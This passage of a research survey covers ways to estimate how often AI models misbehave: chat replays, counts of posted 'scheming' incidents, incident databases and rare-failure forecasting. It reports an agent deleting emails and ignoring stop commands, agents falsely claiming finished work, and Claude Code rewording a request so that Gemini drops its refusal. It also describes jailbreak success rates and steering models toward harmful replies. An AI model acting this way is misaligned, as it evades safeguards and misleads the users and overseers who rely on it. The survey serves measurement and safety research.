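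### Replaying volunteered chats

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to people who agreed to have their chats released without identifying details. People who accept such an offer are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. The chats are also short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds had one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

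Outsiders can still use WildChat for deployment simulation, which needs only realistic prefixes and access to the new model. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The mean multiplicative error was 2.44×, against 1.75× when they replayed recent private conversations. The private data gave clearly more accurate estimates ($p = 0.00014$), but the WildChat error is surprisingly small given that the chats were two or three years old.

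The spread around the average is wide. Sheahan and Carroll added two more models, GPT-5 and o3, and found that 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000 turns, the true rate could easily be 2 or 50.

An auditor may only want to know which of two models misbehaves more. WildChat replays identified the right model 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is statistically significant, but the replays were wrong more than a third of the time, which is too often for anyone to choose a model based on a single category. They did better on calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 showed in the replay at close to its real rate. This is encouraging because the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the model can't have copied it from the old replies in the prefixes.

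Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When OpenAI hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.115$), although with so few categories the test could have missed a real effect. In the five-model version, the error rose from 3.6× to 4.0×, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. That category depends on the content of the model's reasoning, so a grader given only the answer has little evidence for judging it.

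If the developer has published real rates for the previous model, outsiders may be able to use those as a simpler forecast. GPT-5.2's rates forecast GPT-5.4's about as well as the replay of private conversations did, so replaying WildChat would have been unlikely to do better. A public replay is more useful for forecasting the rates of companies that publish none, but OpenAI could validate it only against its own traffic. Williams and colleagues warn that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies' models because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

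Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on other companies' models. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Without real rates, we can't tell whether either method is right. Both may simply be picking up a general improvement in newer models. Sheahan and Carroll also worry that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

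### Counting failures that people post

WildChat at least includes conversations in which nothing went wrong. Screenshots on social media mostly show an assistant doing something odd, because that is why people share them.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected such posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project as a prototype observatory. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the system's developers or users did not intend. The study counts a broader class of "scheming-related incidents", which includes behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. In one, an agent with access to a user's inbox deleted or archived hundreds of emails and ignored several commands to stop. Most of the cases did little or no lasting harm, so the total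 is closer to a count of misbehaviour than of incidents in the sense used here.

The researchers filtered the posts in four steps.

1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. That left 183,420.
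3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and a scheming-related reading more plausible than a mundane one. When in doubt, the model had to choose the lower score. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, using text similarity and then a manual check of 14 viral cases. This left 698 incidents.

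Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a grader one point stricter would have found only 182. In a check on 52 posts, Opus agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers had chosen those posts to include examples of each behaviour, so we can't use the check to estimate how many of the 698 are false alarms.

The headline result is a comparison between the first and last months.

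| Series | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

The rise in incidents is far too large to be due to chance. The three series also grew at different rates, whereas we would expect similar rates if people had only started talking more about AI misbehavior.

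### Does the comparison rule out more use and more posting?

It helps to write the count as a product. Let $E$ be the number of tasks in which the behaviour could occur, $\lambda$ the rate per task, and $q$ the reporting fraction, meaning the share of occurrences that end up in the count. The expected count is $C = E\lambda q$, and the change between two periods is

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} \times \frac{q_2}{q_1}.$$

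The 1.7× series is a rough proxy for the last factor, people's readiness to post. If the proxy is accurate, the number of occurrences grew by a factor of about $4.9/1.7 = 2.9$. This increase would matter even if the rate per task had stayed the same, because someone has to deal with each incident, such as a deleted inbox.

But the comparison gives almost no information about $E$. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several new coding models followed over the winter. An agent with access to files and accounts can do things that a chatbot can't. Suppose, for illustration, that the use of such agents tripled over the five months. Then $3 \times 1.7 = 5.1$, which exceeds the observed rise with no change in how often an agent misbehaves.

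The series is also an imperfect measure of $q$. A vague complaint with a picture can pass the first filter, but a post needs clear evidence to score 5. People may have learned what scheming looks like and which screenshots get attention. More use of coding agents could also improve the evidence, because they leave a record of commands, and often of reasoning, which is more convincing than a chatbot's answer. Either change would raise the number of well-documented posts faster than the number of complaints. There could also be an error in the other direction, because real failures cause complaints. Some of the 1.7× may come from a true increase in misbehaviour, and dividing by it would then remove part of what the study is trying to measure.

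Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, and state that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require a denominator, which can't be obtained with their method. But they also write that "Scheming-related incidents are increasing sharply" and suggest that the counts can indicate changes in prevalence. The data support the more cautious statement. They show that well-documented posts increased sharply and make it fairly likely that the number of occurrences also increased, but the rate per task remains unknown.

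Another objection is that many of the cases may be mistakes rather than deception. A coding agent that claims to have saved a file when it hasn't could be deceiving the user or have lost track of what it did. The researchers call this perhaps their most fundamental problem of interpretation, and told the grader to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The motive matters less when estimating the rate of false claims about completed work, because the user loses the file either way.

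The collection is much stronger as evidence that a behaviour exists outside the laboratory. In one post, Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code then rewrote its request to present the job as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. If the screenshot is authentic, that one case is enough to show that the behaviour occurs in real use, however the researchers found it.

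### What incident databases count

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news articles into events and labels them automatically, also picked up coverage of the study. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, records the nearly 700 cases as a single incident, with 15 articles attached, seven of them from Greek outlets. The monitor labels 14 of the articles as reports of an incident and the other, about the same study, as a hazard because it supposedly reported no direct harm. The monitor's monthly totals mostly reflect what the news covered.

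The AI Incident Database, which accepts public submissions, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases like this one over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, miss slow or diffuse harms, and under-represent technical failures with no human story. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database.

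*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection focused on agents. It drew on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and labels for what the agent did and how the event became public. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those actions (24%) caused real harm.

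The overall share of records that involve harm depends on how much security researchers publish, so the 24% doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure does damage. In the full registry, 179 of the 202 attacks and spontaneous failures seen in real use caused harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the 24% to 40%.

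Differences in sources can also make harm appear to rise with autonomy. Among the 336 records, the share with real harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but the records on assistants come mostly from security researchers, while those on autonomous systems include far more events from real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% from least to most autonomous. Some of the groups behind these figures contain only one or two records, so the figures don't rule out a link between autonomy and harm. Kumar and colleagues say the registry should not be used to estimate failure rates or compare vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

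Epidemiologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from all their lists. If two independent lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and share $m$, the estimated total is $n_1n_2/m$. AI incident lists are far from independent, because journalists find stories on X and databases draw on the news. Famous cases then appear on every list, which makes $m$ too large and the estimated total too small. Kumar and colleagues conclude that duplicates among their sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

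### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Because of these problems, Mengesha and colleagues give the databases a smaller role. The analyst first frames a question in their SORT format (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe), then estimates total harm and total exposure for two successive periods from the best evidence available, which is ranked in tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement, such as a crash register. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and an incident database can supply a minimum for the harm. At tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate (tier 4).

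The two trends together place the risk in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat, the risk is unclassifiable. The categories describe only the direction of each trend, so total harm can grow quickly even when a risk is classified as "mitigating".

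The example of chatbots and self-harm shows why the databases alone can't reliably estimate changes in harm. Estimated harm rose 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, while exposure tripled. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harmful events described in those entries rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of which summarised OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The search counted those users as cases of harm, although they are part of the exposure. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77, but after the analysts removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

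The main estimates came from tier 2 evidence. The analysts used ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic to estimate weekly American users of all chatbots. These estimates rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The analysts multiplied them by OpenAI's 0.15% to get the relevant conversations, $E$, and then by the share of bad replies, $b$, to get the harm, $H$.

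This means that the two estimates are not really separate. Since $H = Eb$, the harm per exposure is

$$\frac{H}{E} = b,$$

and the user numbers cancel, except that they decide how much weight each month gets. If the 0.15% were wrong by a factor of ten in both years, the estimated rates would stay the same. The "mitigating" verdict therefore rests almost entirely on how OpenAI's models did on difficult test conversations. If the share of bad replies in real use was much lower but fell in proportion, the verdict would stand. But scores on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to changes in real use, as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts were for the GPT-5 releases.

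The uncertainty calculation draws harm and exposure independently, so it leaves out this dependence. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, treating these as 95% ranges. With those ranges, and counting a trend as flat if it is within about 5% of no change, a direct calculation gives probabilities of roughly 82% for mitigating, 14% for escalating and 4% for unclassifiable. The published calculation left 32% unclassifiable, and the reason for this much higher figure is unclear. In both calculations, a falling rate is about six times as likely as a rising one, but both would greatly understate the uncertainty if the test results don't carry over to ordinary conversations.

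The framework works worst for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues label cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable", which is probably more accurate than any graph they could have drawn from the same sources.

### Methods from disease surveillance

Public-health agencies have long had to interpret case counts that arrive late and depend on how many people get tested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies public-health methods to the AI Incident Database to assign each kind of incident to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The paper first makes three corrections.

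The first is for reporting delay. If a fraction $F(a)$ of incidents enters the database within $a$ days, the number that happened $a$ days ago is roughly

$$\hat n = \frac{n_{\text{recorded}}}{F(a)}.$$

For self-driving cars, the fitted reporting delays have a median of about 17 days, but roughly a quarter exceed three months and one in eight exceeds a year. The correction would therefore raise a count of three recorded incidents from 90 days ago to about four. Without it, the latest months in a database nearly always look safer than they were. The correction can account only for incidents that somebody will eventually report, and it fails if the delays change.

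The second correction divides by exposure, measured in miles driven or some substitute. The third uses Google searches to remove the effect of media attention, but serious incidents also cause searches, so the adjustment may remove part of a real increase.

Self-driving cars allow an unusually good test of the database because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts from the database and the California reports from January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of only 0.123. Shifting the database by two months, in case the news was late, raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not significant. When they assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

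The sources moved in opposite directions after Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023. Cruise's reported collisions fell almost to zero, while the database's average over the following six months rose slightly because the suspension made the news. The increase was well within chance variation, but a regulator relying on the database would have seen no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions.

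Incidents in the database appear to have become rarer per mile driven between late 2020 and late 2024. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the counts. They may be right, but the decline was not significant ($p = 0.27$), and the calculation divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. They forecast about 0.8 incidents a month for the following year, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. This is close to the long-run average, and it is a forecast of incidents recorded in the database, which evidently differs from the number of collisions.

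No mandatory record of deepfakes exists, so the researchers measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. They found a lasting rise from March 2022. The result held when they varied the model's settings, but those checks cannot show whether bookmarks track the number of deepfakes people make. The measure also leaves out use of commercial face-swapping apps.

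Abraham and colleagues conclude that models based on the database are inadequate and that experts should decide the phase. As an example, they read the reports on self-driving cars and identified the arrival of Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's later withdrawal. Their reasoning is sensible, but they already knew the history. A better test would be to give the reports to outside experts and then compare their judgements with the collision record.

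### When a trend survives unknown selection

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels when comparing two periods. In the earlier formula, this requires $q_1 = q_2$. If people report 2% of incidents in both years and the number of reports doubles, then the number of incidents has also doubled, even if nobody knows that the figure is 2%. Estimating the trend in the incident rate also requires knowing how exposure changed.

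The next example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when the reporting fraction changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million | 2× |
| Incidents per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 5 | 0.5× |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Share reported | 2% | 5% | 2.5× |
| Reports | 20 | 50 | 2.5× |

The system's incident rate per task has halved, but reports have risen 2.5-fold. Dividing by the number of tasks helps only a little, because reports per 100,000 tasks still rise from 0.2 to 0.25. The analyst would still conclude that the system had become more dangerous.

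Even if the reporting fraction for each kind of failure stays constant, the number of posts can grow at a different rate from the number of failures when the mix of failures changes. Suppose that people post about one chatbot failure in 10,000 and one agent failure in 100, because a deleted database is more newsworthy than a wrong answer. In the first month, a million chatbot failures produce 100 posts and 5,000 agent failures produce 50. In a later month, there are still a million chatbot failures, but agent failures have risen to 20,000 and produce 200 posts. The total number of posts has doubled from 150 to 300, while the total number of failures has risen by only 1.5%. Counting the two kinds separately would show the trend in each correctly. A similar change in the mix could have contributed to the 4.9× rise on X if agent failures are easier to document than chatbot failures.

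Analysts can check whether the reporting fraction is stable only by comparing reports with a more complete record of the same events. California's collision reports provided such a record for self-driving cars, and the AI Incident Database matched them poorly. For posts about agents, the record would have to come from developers, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend using developers' internal monitoring data to establish base rates. A developer could publish a monthly count of, for example, files that its agent deleted against instructions, along with the number of tasks, without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could then calculate what share of these events is reported on X and whether that share is changing.

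## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, yet a service with 100 million conversations a week would produce about ten such failures every week. The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the rate. To estimate the rate itself, a forecaster has to learn more from each sampled prompt than whether one reply to it failed.

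The right method depends on why the failure is rare. A failure rate of one in ten million could mean that one conversation in ten million contains a peculiar request that makes the model fail every time, or that every request carries the same one-in-ten-million risk. In the first case, having the model answer the sampled prompts thousands of times would help only if the sample happened to contain such a request. In the second, a handful of prompts would be enough if it were practical to generate and grade tens of millions of replies.

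Most failures presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. The elicitation probability of a prompt $x$, written $p(x)$, is the chance that the model misbehaves when it answers that prompt once. The misbehaviour rate is its average over all use:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[p(x)\right].$$

A single reply gives little information about $p(x)$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's safety training). For each request, they took each model's most likely reply, then sampled 10,000 random replies. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

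| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the replies. If it wrongly flagged even one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to most requests, so the right-hand column may be too high. Still, many requests that look safe after one reply evidently have a small chance of failure.

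### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a sample

For rare prompts that fail often, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, extrapolate from the sampled prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches:

$$\Pr\left[p(x) \ge Q_p(n)\right] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

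In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of $Q_p(1{,}000)$, and the tenth highest is an estimate of $Q_p(100)$. A forecast for 100,000 prompts requires $Q_p(100{,}000)$, which the sample is too small to estimate directly.

Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53, and 50% becomes 0.37. The score grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so extending a line through the scores never produces a forecast above 100%.

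Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative, and fits $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the sample. By definition, a share $1/n$ of prompts scores above $Q_\psi(n)$, the score that corresponds to $Q_p(n)$. Substituting this gives

$$-\ln n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

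The last formula in the paper's own derivation has the opposite sign in front of $b$, which seems to be a misprint. Undoing the score then gives a power law in $n$:

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Suppose the sample gives an elicitation probability of one in a million at $n = 100$ and one in 10,000 at $n = 1{,}000$. Then $-\ln Q_p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under a power law, it falls by another third of its current value each time $n$ grows by a further factor of ten.

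| $n$ | $-\ln Q_p(n)$ | $Q_p(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the sample of 1,000 failed more than about once in 10,000 tries. With the misprinted sign, the same fit would give a rate of about 99% at $n = 100$, but the rate in the sample was one in a million.

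### Why the line might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. Its central theorem concerns the highest of many independent draws. If that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, the distribution must be one of three types. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below $\psi$ is

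$$F(\psi) = \exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right).$$

At high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and $1 - e^{-\varepsilon} \approx \varepsilon$ for tiny $\varepsilon$, so the share of scores above $\psi$ is close to $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$. Its logarithm is then nearly a straight line in $\psi$, with slope $a = -1/\beta$ and intercept $b = \mu/\beta$. The same holds when only the maximum score, not each individual score, follows a Gumbel distribution.

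The theorem doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, or that a sample of 1,000 reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but tests are needed to show whether it can be trusted.

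Extrapolating from the sample can make the forecast too high or too low. If no wording could push a model's failure rate above 5%, the extrapolated line would keep rising past that ceiling and the forecast would be too high. If one user in a million had found a working jailbreak, a sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it and the forecast would be too low, which is the more dangerous error.

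The forecast is also subject to sampling error, because the method uses only ten points. Whatever the size of the sample, these points span one factor of ten in $n$, and the method extrapolates over two or three more. A tail slope estimated from ten points typically has a standard error of about a third. In the worked example, that error alone could put the forecast for 100,000 prompts anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%.

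### What the line can forecast

Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities. The last column continues the worked example, assuming the line holds for all prompts.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts | 1.7% for 100,000 prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 1 in 2.6 million prompts exceeds 10% |
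| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of $n$ prompts once | 12% for 100,000 prompts |

Only aggregate risk is directly related to the misbehaviour rate, $r$. The aggregate risk for a particular set of prompts is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$, and its average over random draws of $n$ prompts is $1 - (1-r)^n$. In the example, $r$ is about 0.13 per 100,000 prompts, so a failure is unlikely in 100,000 prompts but has a 74% chance of occurring in a million. Over 90% of that rate comes from the worst one in every 1,000 prompts. A typical sample of 1,000 would therefore understate the rate badly, even if we knew the exact elicitation probability of every prompt in it.

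Worst-query risk matters more when someone can find a bad prompt and reuse it. A jailbreak that works 1.7% of the time gives an attacker who tries it 100 times an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests about each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each sample, which amounts to a log-normal model of $-\ln p$.

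The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86%, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The next table converts the published average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Measure | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
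| Worst-query risk | 50× | 250× |
| Behaviour frequency | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | 20× | 320× |

The average error was 50×, although 72% of forecasts fell within 10×. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than 3,000× on average. Many of the true values were extremely small, some below $10^{-20}$, and mistaking one chance in $10^{24}$ for one in $10^{20}$ would do no practical harm. In absolute terms, the average error was under two percentage points.

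The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues compare both with an ideal of 50%. However, the worst of $n$ random prompts exceeds $Q_p(n)$ 63% of the time, so a forecaster who knew $Q_p(n)$ exactly would underestimate the risk that often. The 34% therefore points to a stronger upward bias than the comparison with 50% suggests. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models for writing attacks, the forecasts were also slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but a developer that delayed releases over exaggerated risks might soon stop using the forecasts.

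Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model, but a real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

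They also forecast how often system prompts would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a two-option question. According to Anthropic's summary, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was much smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, on the questions for which a developer would need a forecast, where no sampled system prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the other.

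A language model wrote all the requests and system prompts, and the larger set came from the same source as the sample. The experiments therefore test extrapolation to a larger number of requests, but not to the changes in use that follow a release. The largest extrapolation was also only by a factor of about 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to such scales, but checking this would require far more replies than they could feasibly generate.

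### Estimating the chance of a failing prompt

Another approach estimates how often the failing prompts come up. Wu and Hilton (2025) call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the task is to estimate the chance that a prompt drawn at random from a given distribution produces a specified kind of output.

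The researchers studied the problem in small language models with one, two or four layers. The prompts were strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the "failure" was the choice of one particular next token. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true failure rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find any failures in most cases.

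Some of the methods steered towards prompts that made the target token more likely, then corrected for the steering. Others didn't search for a failing prompt, but fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and estimated the probability from its tail. One of these methods split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts, which turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, and steering worked better than fitting a distribution.

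Such a search can still find no failures, and its estimate is then zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happened for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of each activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Their alternative moves through the space of activations in stages, each closer to failure, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. If one activation in ten gets through each of eight stages, the estimate is one in 100 million.

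Which method came out ahead depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. With estimate $\hat r$ and true rate $r$, their penalty is

$$\int_{r}^{\hat r} (t-r)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $r\ln(r/\hat r) - r + \hat r$, which is the rare-event form of the log-likelihood score from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 test. That score is harsher on overestimates. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives Wu and Hilton's score, under which halving the true rate costs about 60% more than doubling it. When the penalties were roughly symmetrical, the staged method won on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates cost much more, recombination could win because of its upward bias.

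Steering towards bad prompts requires a formula for the probability of every possible prompt, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. The results are useful for comparing techniques, but a developer couldn't apply the best techniques directly to usage logs.

### Sampling replies from a less safe model

Where ordinary prompts fail rarely, the forecaster already has the prompts and needs a cheaper way to measure $p(x)$. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered model that misbehaves often, then give each reply a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $U(y \mid x)$ the altered model's. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From $k$ replies drawn from $U$, the estimate is

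$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{M(y_i \mid x)}{U(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Averaging over every reply $U$ might write cancels $U(y \mid x)$ and leaves $\sum_y M(y \mid x)\,h(y)$, which is $p(x)$. This applies to replies the same principle used to weight deliberately skewed samples of conversations. Suppose half of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002. The estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely have contained no failures.

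Angell and colleagues alter the model by taking the average difference between its internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then adding a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes. A larger multiple makes harmful replies more common, but the original model might almost never write those replies. A reply's weight is also the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between replies can become enormous differences in weight. If each of 200 ratios were 0.95, for example, the weight would be about 0.00004. The researchers therefore blend the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens so that later ratios equal 1. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings.

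The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies could be enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, however, 10,000 ordinary replies contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded prompts with no failures from the comparison, so the estimates from ordinary replies are too high for the rarest failures. The evidence is stronger for rates of one in 1,000 and above.

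An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to slight variations on it. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the rewording that raised it most. Picking the largest of 25 changes favors extreme results, but shifts of several factors of ten were common. A developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous question could misjudge the topic's risk by far more than any sampling error.

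Averaging over many wordings works better. Angell and colleagues randomly split the 7,725 rewordings, used 30% to predict how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given risk, and found that the predictions closely matched the results. This is much easier than predicting the risk of requests on new subjects, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

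Developers usually have earlier versions of a model, from before some of its safety training, in which the failure is more common. Logit-path extrapolation blends the next-token probabilities of one earlier version with those of the model itself, measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are frequent, and extends the trend to the model itself.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, go past the earlier version in the unsafe direction. Let $B(u)$ be the probability that the base model gives to token $u$ and $F(u)$ the probability after safety training. The blended model is

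$$\ln P_\alpha(u) = \ln B(u) + \alpha\left[\ln B(u) - \ln F(u)\right] - \ln Z_\alpha,$$

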